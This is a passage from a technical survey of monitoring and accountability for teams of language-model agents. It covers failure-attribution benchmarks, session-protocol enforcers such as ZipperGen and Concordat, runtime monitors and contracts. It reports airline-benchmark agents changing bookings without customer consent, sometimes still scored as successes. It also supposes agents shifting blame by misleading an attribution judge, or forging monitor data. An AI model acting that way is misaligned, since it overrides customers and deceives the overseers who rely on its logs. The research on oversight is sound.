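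The attacker in their model is powerful. It controls the network, has a quantum computer, coordinates all corrupt agents and can copy them. But it must corrupt an agent before that agent starts communicating. The model therefore excludes an agent that goes wrong because of instructions hidden in a message it receives during the session. It also excludes attacks that flood the network, and it assumes that:

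- owners and the authority that certifies their keys are trustworthy;
- the central registry follows the protocol and stays available;
- agents have trustworthy access to their language models and to a shared clock.

Avizheh and colleagues also aim to make every message attributable. In their example, a malicious agent asks a compliant one to help write attack code, and the compliant agent should be able to prove who asked. The agent that opens a session signs its first message. Later messages instead carry a tag computed with a secret key the two agents share. The tag identifies the sender to the receiver, because only these two agents hold the key and the receiver did not write the message. An outsider cannot be sure who wrote it, because the receiver could have attached the same hash value to a different text and computed a matching tag. So if the malicious agent makes its request in a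 later message, the tag alone does not prove to a court what it asked for.

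## Finding the responsible agent in records of language-model teams

An auditor can check a log against a protocol only if somebody declared the protocol beforehand, and most deployed teams of language-model agents have none. When such a team gives a wrong answer, a developer reads the transcript and works out which agent went wrong and at which step.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, turned this work into a task for software, called *failure attribution*. A method receives the transcript of a failed run and has to name one agent and one step. The right answer is the *decisive error*, the earliest step whose correction would have turned failure into success. Write $Z(\tau)=1$ if run $\tau$ fails, and $\tau^{(i,t)}$ for the run with a correct action in place of agent $i$'s mistake at step $t$. Then

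$$
(i^*,t^*) = \arg\min_{(i,t)} \bigl\{\, t \;\bigm|\; Z(\tau)=1 \,\land\, Z(\tau^{(i,t)})=0 \,\bigr\} .
$$

Suppose S quotes €1,200 for 12 items at €10 each, and B accepts and pays. Every message is legal. Either a correct quote from S or a refusal by B would have prevented the overpayment, but the quote is the decisive error because it came first.

Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, Who&When, contains logs of 184 failed runs by 127 teams that tried to answer questions requiring web searches and other tools. Of these logs, 126 come from teams that a program called CaptainAgent assembled, one per question, and 58 come from Magentic-One, a team of five agents designed by hand. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling which agent caused each failure and at which step. When language models were given the same task in 2025, the best scores were 53.5% for identifying the agent and 14.2% for identifying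 the step.

### Fuller records, and a checker that misses a mistake

Who&When records what each agent wrote but not what it read. If an agent reports a wrong figure, the log may not show whether it made the mistake or received it. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that developers cannot reliably attribute at least 21% of Who&When failures from such logs.

Their own benchmark, TraceElephant, has 220 failed runs from CaptainAgent, Magentic-One and SWE-Agent. SWE-Agent is a single coding agent, but the benchmark counts its planning and tool-use modules as separate components. A small program between the agents and their language model copies every request and reply, so the record of each step includes everything the agent received, what it produced, and the arguments and results of any tool it used. Each run also comes with the task, the agents' prompts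 and tools, a description of the system's design, and code to rerun it.

Chen and colleagues then removed parts of the record to see how much each part helped. The judge was GPT-4o, which was also given the correct answer to the task. It read the whole record at once in one method and looked up individual steps as needed in the other.

| What the judge could read | Whole record at once: agent / step | Looking up steps: agent / step |
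|---|---|---|
| Everything | 62% / 28% | 66% / 30% |
| No prompts, tools or system design | 55% / 21% | 57% / 23% |
| No step inputs | 54% / 18% | 56% / 19% |
| Outputs only, as in Who&When | 51% / 16% | 54% / 17% |

The paper reports a 76% relative gain in step accuracy, from 17% to 30%. Even with everything on record, GPT-4o named the wrong step in seven runs out of ten. Early mistakes were especially hard to find in Magentic-One's runs. The judge located 8% of the decisive steps that fell in the first third of a run and 52% of those in the last third, where symptoms appear soon after the mistake.

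TraceElephant also uses a different rule to assign fault. Its annotators blame the earliest step at which failure becomes inevitable. If an agent invents a fact and a later agent has the explicit job of checking facts, the run can still succeed until the checker approves the invention, so the annotators blame the checker's step.

Who&When's definition and TraceElephant's can name different agents for the same run. Suppose the purchase also includes an auditor whose job is to check quotes, and the auditor approves the €1,200. Who&When's definition names S, because correcting S's quote would have prevented the failure and S acted first. TraceElephant's definition names the auditor. Künnemann and colleagues' causal definition of accountability would hold the two jointly responsible, since neither mistake was enough alone. A developer would want to fix both agents, but a method that has to name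 one will be marked wrong on one of the two benchmarks.

The rule also depends on knowing whose job it was to check. Chen and colleagues' annotators inferred this from the record. Working independently, they agreed at 0.72 on the agent and 0.64 on the step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They settled the uncertain cases by discussion.

### BLADE: auditing each handoff

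A transcript often contains the same wrong claim many times, though only one agent introduced it. In an example from *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026), a team has to find the two birthplaces of US presidents that are farthest apart. Its code correctly returns Braintree and Honolulu, but the next agent reports Honolulu and Quincy, and the final answer repeats this. Tracing the answer leads back through both agents to the code, but doesn't show where the error was introduced.

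BLADE looks for that point in three stages. All its judgments come from Jev, a model that returns probabilities for a fixed list of options instead of writing text.

1. **Dependency graph.** For each event in the log, Jev picks the earlier event that it mainly depends on, repeats, contradicts or repairs, with "none" as an option. These are four separate questions. BLADE keeps every link with a probability of at least 0.3.
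2. **Handoff audit.** For each event, BLADE selects up to two of the sources that it most probably depends on. Jev then chooses one of nine labels for how the event used each source, given the requirements stated in the task.
3. **Diagnosis.** Jev reads the full log together with the links and the audit's findings, and picks the decisive step. BLADE blames the agent that acted there.

The nine labels fall into three groups:

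| Group | How the receiving event used its source |
|---|---|
| Kept | Used it faithfully; did not really use it; the log doesn't show |
| Breach | Took a guess as fact; used information that does not fit the task; misread it; corrected one error but added another |
| Inherited or repaired | Passed on an existing error; corrected an error |

In the example, the step from the code to the first report is a misreading, and the step from that report to the answer only passes on the error. BLADE records findings from the second and third groups when the receiving event is an agent's own decision. The *blame graph* consists of these findings, the links, the events and the task's requirements.

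Guo and colleagues take the idea from Findler and Felleisen's software contracts, which are conditions that a program can evaluate. In BLADE, a model instead judges whether an agent met its duties to preserve a source's meaning and respect the task. The researchers set these duties, and the agents never agreed to them. BLADE therefore treats the findings as hints. The final prompt includes a warning that they may be wrong, and Jev may choose a step that has no finding.

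In tests on four sets of logs, the links alone sometimes improved step accuracy and sometimes reduced it. Adding the audit's findings raised accuracy on every set, by 2.4 to 3.4 percentage points over the links alone. Auditing every possible handoff required many times as many judgments and was no better on three of the four sets.

Individual findings are weak evidence on natural failures, though. In Who&When, 11.9% of decisions with a breach finding were the decisive step, against 5.2% of decisions without one. The corresponding figures were 59.5% and 9.8% for Magentic-One runs from Who&When Pro, a later benchmark whose makers inserted one error into each run. Guo and colleagues also found that in 636 of those 811 runs, the inserted error could be identified from the recorded instructions, because it was the only event that differed from its entry in the team's ledger. They removed the ledger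 before testing.

### Current scores on the same logs

*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called EMFA. It finds the step where the failure becomes visible, traces the information used there back to earlier steps, and labels where a deviation was introduced, passed on, changed or corrected. It separately looks for loops in which agents repeat an action without progress. Each search produces at most two candidates. A model then judges, for each candidate, whether a minimal repair would have prevented the failure.

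*DCFA*, by Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), also builds a dependency graph and picks a suspect. Then, for each of the suspect's neighbours in the graph, a model corrects the log up to that step and predicts the outcome, and DCFA measures how much closer the prediction comes to the correct answer. Unlike BLADE and EMFA, DCFA therefore needs the correct answer.

The table gives results on Who&When. "Plain prompt" means that a model reads the whole log and names the agent and step.

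| Method | Judge | Results from | Magentic-One logs: agent / step | CaptainAgent logs: agent / step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | GPT-4o | Liao and colleagues | 48.3% / 5.2% | 59.5% / 15.9% |
| Plain prompt | Jev | Guo and colleagues | 50.0% / 24.1% | 64.3% / 50.0% |
| BLADE | Jev | Guo and colleagues | 58.6% / 31.0% | 66.7% / 54.0% |
| EMFA | GPT-4o | Liao and colleagues | 74.1% / 32.8% | 66.7% / 50.0% |
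| DCFA | Best of six models | Wang and colleagues | not reported / 24.1% | not reported / 53.2% |

Across all 184 logs combined, BLADE identifies the right step in 46.7% and EMFA in 44.6%, about three times the best score of 2025. BLADE identifies the right agent in 64.1% and EMFA in 69.0%, a much smaller gain over the original 53.5%.

Most of BLADE's lead over the 2025 score comes from its judge. Replacing GPT-4o with Jev raises the plain prompt's pooled step accuracy from 12.5% to 41.8%, and the graph and audit add another five percentage points. EMFA scores nearly as high with GPT-4o, so its structure must contribute a lot. But on the CaptainAgent steps it scores only about 40% with three newer open-weight models, against 50% with GPT-4o, which suggests that its prompts suit GPT-4o in particular.

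Small differences in the table mean little. EMFA beats BLADE in step accuracy by only one of the 58 Magentic-One logs. Which method comes out best also depends on how researchers implement the rival methods. Guo and colleagues rebuilt seven rivals around Jev, including FALAT. Their version of FALAT identified the right agent in 48.3% of the Magentic-One logs, while Liao and colleagues list FALAT at 73.0%.

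Training may help more than further prompting. In *ASCon*, Jiang, Ran and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on labelled runs. It correctly identified the agent 81.0% of the time and the step 63.3% of the time, while the best model without such training identified the step 32.7% of the time. These scores can't go in the table because the test set, TracerTraj, contains different runs.

### Would correcting that step have changed the outcome?

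Calling an error decisive is a claim about how the run would have gone without it. BLADE, EMFA and DCFA all have a model imagine that alternative run, and the annotators of Who&When also relied on reading transcripts. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) argues that reading a finished transcript cannot separate a cause of failure from something that merely occurred alongside it. It proposes restoring the system to the moment before the suspected mistake, changing only the mistake, and letting the system run.

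With random agents, one such rerun proves little. Suppose a team that failed would succeed in 40% of reruns from step $t$ with nothing corrected. If somebody then corrects a harmless slip at $t$ and reruns once, the team succeeds with probability 40%, and the slip looks decisive. A fair test compares two rates, each from many reruns:

$$
\text{effect of step } t = P(\text{success} \mid \text{step } t \text{ corrected}) - P(\text{success} \mid \text{step } t \text{ kept}) .
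$$

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) uses a related form of this approach. It resamples a step from the same agent and measures how the distribution of outcomes shifts. So far, the evidence that it finds true causes comes from synthetic examples.

A saved state can fail to restore the earlier moment exactly. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools fail at random, restored each one several times, and continued with a fixed program in place of a language model. The restored copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved state had left out the current position in the stream of random numbers that decided which tool calls failed, and saving that position too removed every difference. Comparing the copies only with one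 another would have missed the problem. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found no existing replay method that reports a comparison with the original run. The final grade never changed, so the experiment doesn't show that the flaw would alter a verdict.

TraceElephant comes with runnable systems, which Chen and colleagues used to test suspected steps. They corrected a step, let the team continue for three more, and checked whether it behaved as expected. This raised step accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3%. They stopped after three steps because even a good correction might not lead to success when the system's design caused the failure. Many failures were of this kind, and those runs may contain no decisive error.

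The definition of a decisive mistake is also open to dispute. Zhang and colleagues specify that after the correction, later actions are adjusted "to ensure correctness". Taken literally, this makes the first mistake in a run decisive even if it was harmless, as long as the task could still be completed, because everything after it is now correct. Liao and colleagues let the later steps unfold by themselves, so the agents may repeat their earlier mistakes. TraceElephant's "inevitable" criterion has the reverse problem, because a random agent might still recover at almost any step, so strictly speaking, failure is hardly ever inevitable before the end.

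Wang and colleagues change the definition for runs that no single correction can turn into a success, and choose the step whose correction reduces the failure most. In their example, a team has to find the missing character in a short program. One agent returns an incomplete description of the programming language, the orchestrator passes it on unchecked, and four steps after the first error an assistant makes up an answer. Wang and colleagues blame the assistant, but an annotator who puts more weight on the source of the error could reasonably choose the first agent.

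Experts do disagree in this way. Who&When's annotators were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels before discussing them. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, a 2026 benchmark paper, finds similar disagreement among experts and among repeated answers from one model, and concludes that many failures have several plausible attributions. Scoring against a single label therefore marks some defensible answers as wrong. *VerifyMAS* (Qiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) avoids part of this problem by allowing the output to be a set of agents, each paired with a type of error, or a verdict that the evidence is insufficient.

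### An accuracy rate and a blame set

Jia and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, every blame set contains a culprit. BLADE's agent score of 64.1% is an average over 184 benchmark failures, so an operator can't use it to determine whether a particular verdict is right. An operator who replaced the agent BLADE named each time would have replaced the wrong one in about a third of those runs.

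The score may not carry over to other teams either, especially hostile ones. Who&When contains accidental failures, and Who&When Pro contains inserted ones. An agent trying to shift blame could write its messages to mislead the judge, for instance by "correcting" another agent's sound result. BLADE's prompts tell Jev to treat the log as evidence and not as instructions, but Guo and colleagues did not test BLADE against such an agent.

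However, attribution covers failures that the blame theorem does not. An agent that reports Quincy instead of Braintree violates no session type, so the monitor would raise no alarm and produce no blame set. Attribution also identifies a single agent, whereas a blame set may contain a chain of ancestors.

### What a declared protocol would add

With a protocol, reading a transcript would involve less guesswork. A program could find every out-of-order message exactly, without a language model. If a run stopped because a message never came, the contracts would show whose turn it was. Loops would be easier to find if the protocol limited the number of rounds. Finding them matters, since EMFA's step accuracy on the CaptainAgent logs fell from 50.0% to 33.3% without its search for loops.

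The protocol could also declare who has to check what, which is the information TraceElephant's rule for missed corrections needs. If the auditor's local type has it receive each quote and then send either approve or reject, nobody has to infer from a prompt that checking was its job, and anyone can see that it sent approve. Declared messages would also supply part of BLADE's dependency graph, since they specify what information each agent should have received before it acted.

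A condition on the quote would let a monitor stop the €1,200 before B sees it, but no such condition is available for most of what these teams write. Quincy and Braintree are both valid text, so a person or a model still has to judge the content by comparing the report with what the code returned.

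## Session protocols applied to language-model agents

Several recent systems let developers declare and enforce protocols for language-model agents. None can type-check the model itself, so they apply the protocol to the program that calls the model, the list of tools it can use, or the messages it sends and receives.

### ZipperGen: a protocol for the program around the model

Bollig and colleagues built their projection, which adds control messages automatically, into a Python framework called ZipperGen. A developer writes one global workflow out of messages, local actions, conditionals and loops. An action can be a model call, a tool call or a human decision. The workflow fixes the types of an action's inputs and outputs but not the values. Every conditional or loop has an *owner*, the one participant that decides which way it goes. The purchase could look like this:

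```
msg B(text) -> S(text)
act S : amount = make_quote(text)
msg S(amount) -> B(amount)
act B : ok = decide(amount)
if ok@B then {
    msg B(amount) -> P(amount)
    act P : paid = transfer(amount)
    msg P(paid) -> S(paid)
    act S : receipt = write_receipt(paid)
    msg S(receipt) -> B(receipt)
} else { }
```

Here `make_quote` and `decide` can be model calls. The workflow needs no accept, reject or cancel message, because projection supplies a replacement. Let $G_\top$ and $G_\bot$ be the two branches, and let $R$ be the participants other than B that appear in either branch. The projection onto a participant $A$ is then

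$$
\pi_A(\text{if } c@B \text{ then } G_\top \text{ else } G_\bot) =
\begin{cases}
\text{evaluate } c \text{, send the result to all of } R \text{, follow } \pi_B(G_\top) \text{ or } \pi_B(G_\bot) & \text{if } A = B\\
\text{receive the result from } B \text{, follow } \pi_A(G_\top) \text{ or } \pi_A(G_\bot) & \text{if } A \in R\\
\text{do nothing} & \text{otherwise}
\end{cases}
$$

In the purchase, B's program sends true or false to both S and P, and P then either waits for the payment or ends. Ordinary projection fails if P receives no message after a rejection, but this projection succeeds for every well-typed workflow because every agent with a part in either branch receives the decision.

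The same rule prevents B from telling S that it accepts while telling P that it cancels. The model decides once, in `decide`, and B's program sends the stored result to both. B can still contradict itself if someone tampers with that program.

Control messages also help participants read messages in the right order. In one of the paper's examples, a planner sends its plan to a human reviewer and, without waiting, to an executor. The reviewer and executor both report to an orchestrator, which has to read the critique before the result. If the orchestrator read whichever message arrived first, a fast executor could leave the run unable to finish correctly. After projection, the planner uses a control message to tell the orchestrator that a critique is coming, so the orchestrator waits for the reviewer first.

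### What the deadlock theorem assumes

Bollig and colleagues prove that the projected programs carry out exactly the runs that the workflow describes, apart from the added control messages. They also prove deadlock-freedom. Let $\mathcal{D}$ be the projected programs, $[\![\mathcal{D}]\!]$ their complete runs and $[\![\mathcal{D}]\!]_{\text{pref}}$ their partial runs. Then

$$
\forall M \in [\![\mathcal{D}]\!]_{\text{pref}}\;\; \exists M' \in [\![\mathcal{D}]\!] :\; M \preceq M'
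$$

where $M \preceq M'$ means that $M'$ continues $M$ for every participant. In other words, however far a run has got, it still has a way to finish. The proof assistant Lean has verified both proofs, though they concern the mathematical definitions and not the Python code.

The theorems hold under these conditions:

- Every participant runs its projected program.
- Channels deliver messages in order.
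- Every model call returns, and its reply parses into a value of the declared type.
- Every loop ends.

The condition on model calls is the hardest to meet. The theory treats a model call as a single event that can always happen next. If a real call hangs, the theorem is not violated, because the theory still allows the run to finish, but the other participants wait forever. If the model writes a paragraph where the program needs a true-or-false value, the theorem no longer applies to the run. Bollig and colleagues defer non-returning calls and timeouts to future work. ZipperGen records messages and results in a database so that a restarted workflow can resume where it stopped, but the theorem doesn't cover crashes.

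Their main example is a medical diagnosis by two models:

1. A user sends both models a patient's notes and a possible diagnosis, such as sepsis.
2. Each model gives a verdict with reasons, without having seen the other's.
3. The second model sends its verdict to the first, whose program checks whether the two agree.
4. While they disagree and rounds remain, they exchange verdicts and reasons, reconsider, and check again.
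5. The first model's program sends the user the agreed verdict, or "unknown" if there is none.

The first participant decides each round whether the loop continues and sends that decision to the second in a control message. The theorem guarantees that neither participant will wait for a message the other will never send. Ordinary code counts the rounds and enforces the limit on them. Bollig and colleagues use the example to illustrate the language and do not measure diagnostic accuracy.

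ZipperGen can also let a model write the workflow at runtime. A validator rejects workflows with syntax or type errors, and the theorem covers any workflow that passes. In a small test, models had to write workflows that split an arithmetic expression among three calculators and returned 0 for the whole expression if a divisor was zero. Each model had ten runs of up to eight attempts each. GPT-4.1 produced a valid workflow on its first attempt in all ten runs, but only six gave the right number. The other four replaced only the division with 0 and returned −10. GPT-4.1 mini needed about four attempts on average and was right in nine runs. GPT-4o mini and two small Qwen models never produced a valid workflow. ZipperGen's website accordingly claims freedom from deadlock only "for the coordination layer".

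### Concordat: withholding tools from the model

Concordat, Sikaroudi's Python library, governs one agent at a time by changing which tools its model can use. A protocol in Concordat is a tuple

$$
(Q, A, q_0, F, \delta), \qquad \delta : Q \times A \to 2^{Q}
$$

with states $Q$, actions $A$, an initial state $q_0$, final states $F$ and a function $\delta$ that gives the possible next states. An action can have several next states because its result may decide between them. Developers write an ordinary Python class and mark each method with the state in which the agent may use it. For an agent that handles refunds, the protocol is:

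| State | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| start | verify_identity | verified or denied |
| verified | propose_refund | awaiting_approval |
| awaiting_approval | approve_refund, by a human | refunded or denied |

When the developer defines the class, Concordat checks that the protocol is well formed:

- It has at least one final state.
- Final states allow no actions.
- Every allowed action leads to at least one state.
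- The agent can reach every state from the initial one.
- The agent can reach a final state from every state.

The last condition rules out dead ends, but it guarantees only that a path to the end exists. The model may still stop replying, or the human may never answer the request for approval.

On each turn, Concordat gives the model only the tools that the current state allows. In the state `verified`, for example, the refund agent's model gets only `propose_refund`. Concordat also turns off parallel tool calls, so each call starts from the state the last one produced. If the model calls a withheld tool, it gets an error message and the tool does not run. The model can request a human step, but an approver supplied by the application makes the decision.

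In the first live run, withholding tools led the model to treat an earlier result as unreliable because the tool that had produced it was no longer on the list. Sikaroudi then explained in the prompt that tools appear step by step.

A team can also extend an agent by writing a subclass, which could introduce a shortcut. Concordat rejects a subclass if any of its runs, with the new actions hidden, is not a run of the parent. The subclass must also end in one of the parent's final states, and steps done by a human in the parent must still be done by a human. To check this, Concordat explores every pair $(q, K)$, where $q$ is the subclass's current state and $K$ is the set of states the parent could be in after the same shared actions. Suppose `FastRefundAgent` adds an action `instant_refund` that leads directly from `start` to `refunded`. The parent has no such action, so $K$ remains $\{\text{start}\}$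 when the subclass moves to `refunded`. Concordat rejects the subclass because `refunded` is not in $K$.

This check covers the order of steps but not what new code does. A subclass could add a tool that pays out money and returns to the same state, and the check would pass because the parent's steps still occur in the right order. The check also lets a subclass drop options that the parent offered, so it preserves safety but not everything other participants may rely on.

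Concordat also limits tokens and tool calls. When an agent hands work to another, it gives up part of its own allowance, so the two cannot both spend it. An early version accepted negative amounts, which let an agent increase its allowance by splitting it. Sikaroudi fixed the error in the next version.

### The airline tests

Sikaroudi tested Concordat on the airline tasks in which simulated customers refuse to confirm a change the first time the agent asks. The protocol had two working states, *chatting* and *confirmed*. The agent could look things up in either state but could change bookings only in *confirmed*. A customer message containing "yes", "yep" or "yeah" moved the session to *confirmed*, and any other customer message moved it back to *chatting*.

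| Model | Agent | Tasks passed | Runs with an unconfirmed change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Standard | 112 of 128 | 29 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Concordat | 105 of 128 | 0 |
| gpt-4.1 | Standard | 20 of 50 | 13 |
| gpt-4.1 | Concordat | 22 of 50 | 0 |

Concordat's scores of zero unconfirmed changes follow from the design, because the gate and the metric use the same definition of consent. The gate allows a change only if the customer's latest message contains an explicit yes, and the metric counts a change as unconfirmed only if that yes is missing. In a run before the pressure tests, Sikaroudi used a looser gate that also accepted "go ahead". When he rescored that run with the strict definition, one of Concordat's changes counted as unconfirmed.

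Checking for a keyword is also a crude test of consent because, as Sikaroudi notes, "yes, but not that one" would pass. After a single "yes", the agent can use any tool that changes a booking until the customer writes again, so it could make a different change from the one it described.

The standard agent's violations are stronger evidence because the design did not determine them in advance. Sikaroudi read the customer's message before each of 49 flagged changes. In 47 cases the customer pushed back or did not confirm anything, and in the other two the customer said "go ahead" without saying yes. In one gpt-4.1 task, a customer who wanted to downgrade a family's flights pushed back, and the standard agent made a new booking that nobody had requested. The Concordat agent asked again, got a yes and made the one correct change.

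τ-bench's own scoring missed most of the violations. In the first Haiku run with pressure, the standard agent made unconfirmed changes in 13 tasks, and 8 of them still received full reward. The benchmark compares the final database with the expected one, and it can match even if the customer never agreed.

Breaking the rule also accounts for most of the standard agent's extra task successes with Haiku. Thirteen runs succeeded only with the standard agent and 6 only with Concordat. In 11 of the 13, the standard agent made the change without a yes, while the Concordat agent transferred the customer to a human after repeated refusals.

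Sikaroudi then instructed the Concordat agent to keep asking instead of transferring the customer. It passed two more gpt-4.1 tasks than the standard agent and transferred fewer customers (7 versus 11). Neither difference in task success is statistically significant. The prompt and the model changed together, so the tests do not show how much the new instructions helped.

The restriction worked mainly by withholding calls from the agent, rather than by rejecting calls it made. In the first Haiku run with pressure, the Concordat agent tried only once to change a booking before getting a yes. That run cost $1.64, against $1.76 for the standard agent. With gpt-4.1, the Concordat agent cost slightly more, at $3.47 against $3.13, because its conversations were longer.

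### llmsessioncontract: stopping after a violation

A monitor can instead check each message after the model has produced it. *llmcontract*, a Python library distributed as llmsessioncontract, does this for one participant. It builds on the theory of Bartolo Burlò and colleagues, who proved that no monitor can both catch every violation and avoid all false alarms. The developer writes the participant's local type as a line of text. For the buyer, it would be:

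```
!request.?quote.!{accept.!pay.?receipt.end, reject.!cancel.end}
```

The library turns this into an automaton and returns one of three results for each message. `Ok` means the message is allowed, and `Violation` means it is not. After a violation, the monitor halts and returns `Blocked` for every later message, including those that would have been legal. The buyer's model therefore cannot retry with the right message unless the developer starts a new monitor.

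Halting is cautious, since a model that has broken the protocol once may do so again, but the library does not notify the other participants. If the buyer accepts and then sends `cancel` instead of `pay`, its monitor halts, while S and P keep waiting as if the buyer had crashed.

Unlike an ordinary local type, the notation also omits a message's sender, receiver and content type, giving only its direction and label. The buyer's monitor would therefore accept a message labelled `receipt` from the payment agent, although only the seller should send one.

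The labels the developer chooses determine how much the monitor catches. In one example from the documentation, every tool request has the label `ToolCall`, so the monitor can check that a result follows each request, but not that the agent searches for flights before booking one. *Built llmsessioncontract on AgentMiddleware*, a post on the forum of the agent framework LangChain, shows a version in which transitions refer to particular tools. Its example permits a call to the booking tool only after the user approves.

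### Causal past logic: deciding from what an agent can know

A monitor with access to only one participant's messages cannot check a rule that depends on what several others have done, but a complete log of the system may contain events that the participant could not yet have known about. *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (Bollig, 2026) extends ZipperGen with conditions that use only events *causally visible* to the participant making the decision. An event is causally visible if it happened earlier at that participant, or if a chain of messages could have carried information about it to that participant.

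In Bollig's example, a Committer decides whether to merge a change to a program. A TestRunner tests the change while a Security agent scans it. The Committer may merge only if both have approved this version, with no later problem visible. For the tests, the condition is

$$
@\text{TestRunner}.\textit{candidate} = \textit{candidate} \;\land\; @\text{TestRunner}\bigl((\textit{status}\neq\text{failed} \land \textit{status}\neq\text{pending})\;\mathsf{S}\;\textit{status}=\text{passed}\bigr)
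$$

$@\text{TestRunner}$ refers to the TestRunner's latest event visible to the Committer, and $\mathsf{S}$ means "since". The first part checks that the result is for the version the Committer is about to merge. The second checks that this version has passed and that no failure or new round of testing has followed.

Suppose the TestRunner reports a pass to the Committer and then finds a failure, but the failure message has not arrived when the Committer decides. Bollig's condition holds, so the Committer merges the change. An observer with a complete log ordered by sending time would have blocked the merge. The condition shows that the decision was justified by what the Committer could know, but it does not prevent a bad merge. The designer could prevent one by making the Committer wait for a final message that the TestRunner sends only after finishing all its tests.

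Each participant's monitor keeps a count of the events it knows about at every other participant, together with the relevant values and the truth of each part of the conditions at the latest of those events. The monitor attaches this information to every message its participant sends. The receiver's monitor copies an entry if the sender's count for that participant is higher than its own. Bollig proves that after every event $e$, the monitor's result for a condition $\varphi$ is correct:

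$$
\text{result}_e(\varphi) = 1 \iff M, e \models \varphi .
$$

Here $M$ is the run, and $M, e \models \varphi$ means that the condition $\varphi$ holds at $e$, given what is visible there. The theorem assumes that each message carries the sender's true monitor data, which is a strong assumption if a participant may be Byzantine. A compromised TestRunner could attach a false report about Security with a very high count, and the Committer's monitor would overwrite the real report with it.

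Monitoring adds little overhead. For the code-review condition, the monitor took 0.05 to 0.07 milliseconds per event and added 1.2 kilobytes to each message. With 8 participants and a condition that tracked 128 variables, it took about 3 milliseconds per event and added 58 kilobytes to each message. These times exclude sending the data.

Bollig also asked gpt-6-astra to write conditions of this kind from short descriptions. The model produced three workflows for each of two tasks, and all six final versions gave the expected results. In one run, it first applied "since" to the wrong participant's history, but corrected the mistake after its own tests exposed it.

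### Syntropy: using types to check a protocol that a model wrote

*Specification-Guided Synthesis of Deadlock-Free Communication Protocol Refinements with Large Language Models* (Li, Hou and Yoshida, 2026) uses a language model to write local types and session-type theory to check them. The system, Syntropy, looks for *refinements*, local types that can safely replace an existing one. For example, an aggregator that reads an update from one client and then from another could read them in the opposite order, because messages wait in queues. If it stopped reading the second client's updates while the other participants kept the old protocol, the system could deadlock.

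No algorithm can decide in every case whether a refinement is safe when messages are queued. Syntropy therefore uses a checker that accepts only safe refinements but may reject some safe ones. While the model writes, a faster check discards partial outputs that cannot become valid. For one fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model, these checks raised the share of well-formed outputs that passed a reference checker from 60.4% to 99.2%. Across five models, the share with the checks ranged from 95.6% to 99.5%. The reference checker may also reject safe refinements, so some of the outputs that failed may be safe.

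Li and colleagues also tried two much larger models with the same prompts but without fine-tuning. GPT-5.5 produced refinements for only 18% of the test protocols and DeepSeek-V4-Pro for 4%, although most of these refinements were valid. A valid refinement preserves the session's safety and deadlock-freedom if the agents follow it, but another mechanism has to make them follow it.

### Which guarantees cover the whole group

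Of the systems that control running agents, only ZipperGen comes with a proof of deadlock-freedom for the whole group.

| System | What the protocol controls | Guarantee | Who it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZipperGen | The program around each model | Proof that messages follow the workflow and that the group does not deadlock | All participants |
| Causal past logic | Decisions in a ZipperGen workflow | Proof that each condition is evaluated correctly from visible events | The participant that decides, relying on data from the others |
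| Concordat | The tools offered to the model | Tool calls follow the declared order, and a path to a final state exists | One agent |
| llmsessioncontract | The labels of messages | The monitor flags a forbidden label and then halts | One participant |

Checking agents individually does not guarantee that they will work correctly as a group. The cautious buyer that requires a receipt before paying and the seller that requires payment first would each pass all five conditions as Concordat agents, but they would deadlock together. Concordat has no global protocol that would expose the problem, and Sikaroudi lists projection from a multiparty protocol as future work.

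With llmsessioncontract, a developer could derive every participant's type from the same global protocol and give each participant its own monitor. This would resemble the networks that Bocchi and colleagues studied, but their theorems would not automatically apply. Their monitors take each message's recipient into account and drop forbidden messages, whereas llmsessioncontract ignores the other party's identity and halts on a forbidden message.

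ZipperGen's guarantee depends on controlling every participant's program. The current implementation does this by running every participant as a thread of one Python program. As a next step, Bollig and colleagues suggest deriving monitors from the global workflow. These monitors could also check a seller run by another company, but the deadlock theorem would still not cover that seller.

ZipperGen also does not specify what happens inside an action. If an airline agent's whole conversation with a customer were one action, the model could change a booking without consent and still return a value of the right type. Concordat could restrict the tools within that action while ZipperGen coordinated the agent with others, but neither paper tests the combination. The deadlock theorem would still require the action to return, which might never happen if a Concordat agent kept asking the customer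 for consent and didn't get it.

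## Assumption-and-guarantee contracts for language-model agents

An *assume-guarantee contract* states what a component assumes about its surroundings and what it guarantees if that assumption holds. For example, a seller that cannot inspect the agents it deals with can still state what it promises and on what condition. Engineers use these contracts to design systems in which software controls physical equipment, and several groups have adapted them to language-model agents.

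### Dividing responsibility between a component and its surroundings

Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, start from the standard definition. A contract is a triple $C = (V, A, G)$, where $V$ is a set of variables, $A$ is the set of runs that fit the assumption and $G$ is the set of runs that fit the guarantee. Write $B(M)$ for all the runs that component $M$ can produce, and $\overline{A}$ for the runs in which the assumption fails. Then $M$ satisfies the contract if

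$$
B(M) \subseteq G \cup \overline{A} .
$$

So $M$ must keep its guarantee whenever the assumption holds, and may do anything when it fails.

Suppose the seller, S, assumes that the money has arrived whenever P reports `paid`, and guarantees a receipt after every such report. This gives four cases:

| P's report | S sends a receipt | S sends no receipt |
|---|---|---|
| True | Nobody is at fault | S is at fault |
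| False | S's surroundings are at fault | S's surroundings are at fault |

If the bank declines the transfer and P reports `paid` anyway, every message still fits its session type, but under the contract, the fault lies outside S. The contract does not identify P as the source, because S's surroundings also include B, the bank and the network. Identifying P requires a separate contract in which P guarantees that it reports only completed transfers. If that contract assumes that the bank's answers are correct, P is not at fault either when the bank gives a wrong answer.

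To find out whether the assumption held, a judge needs the bank's records.

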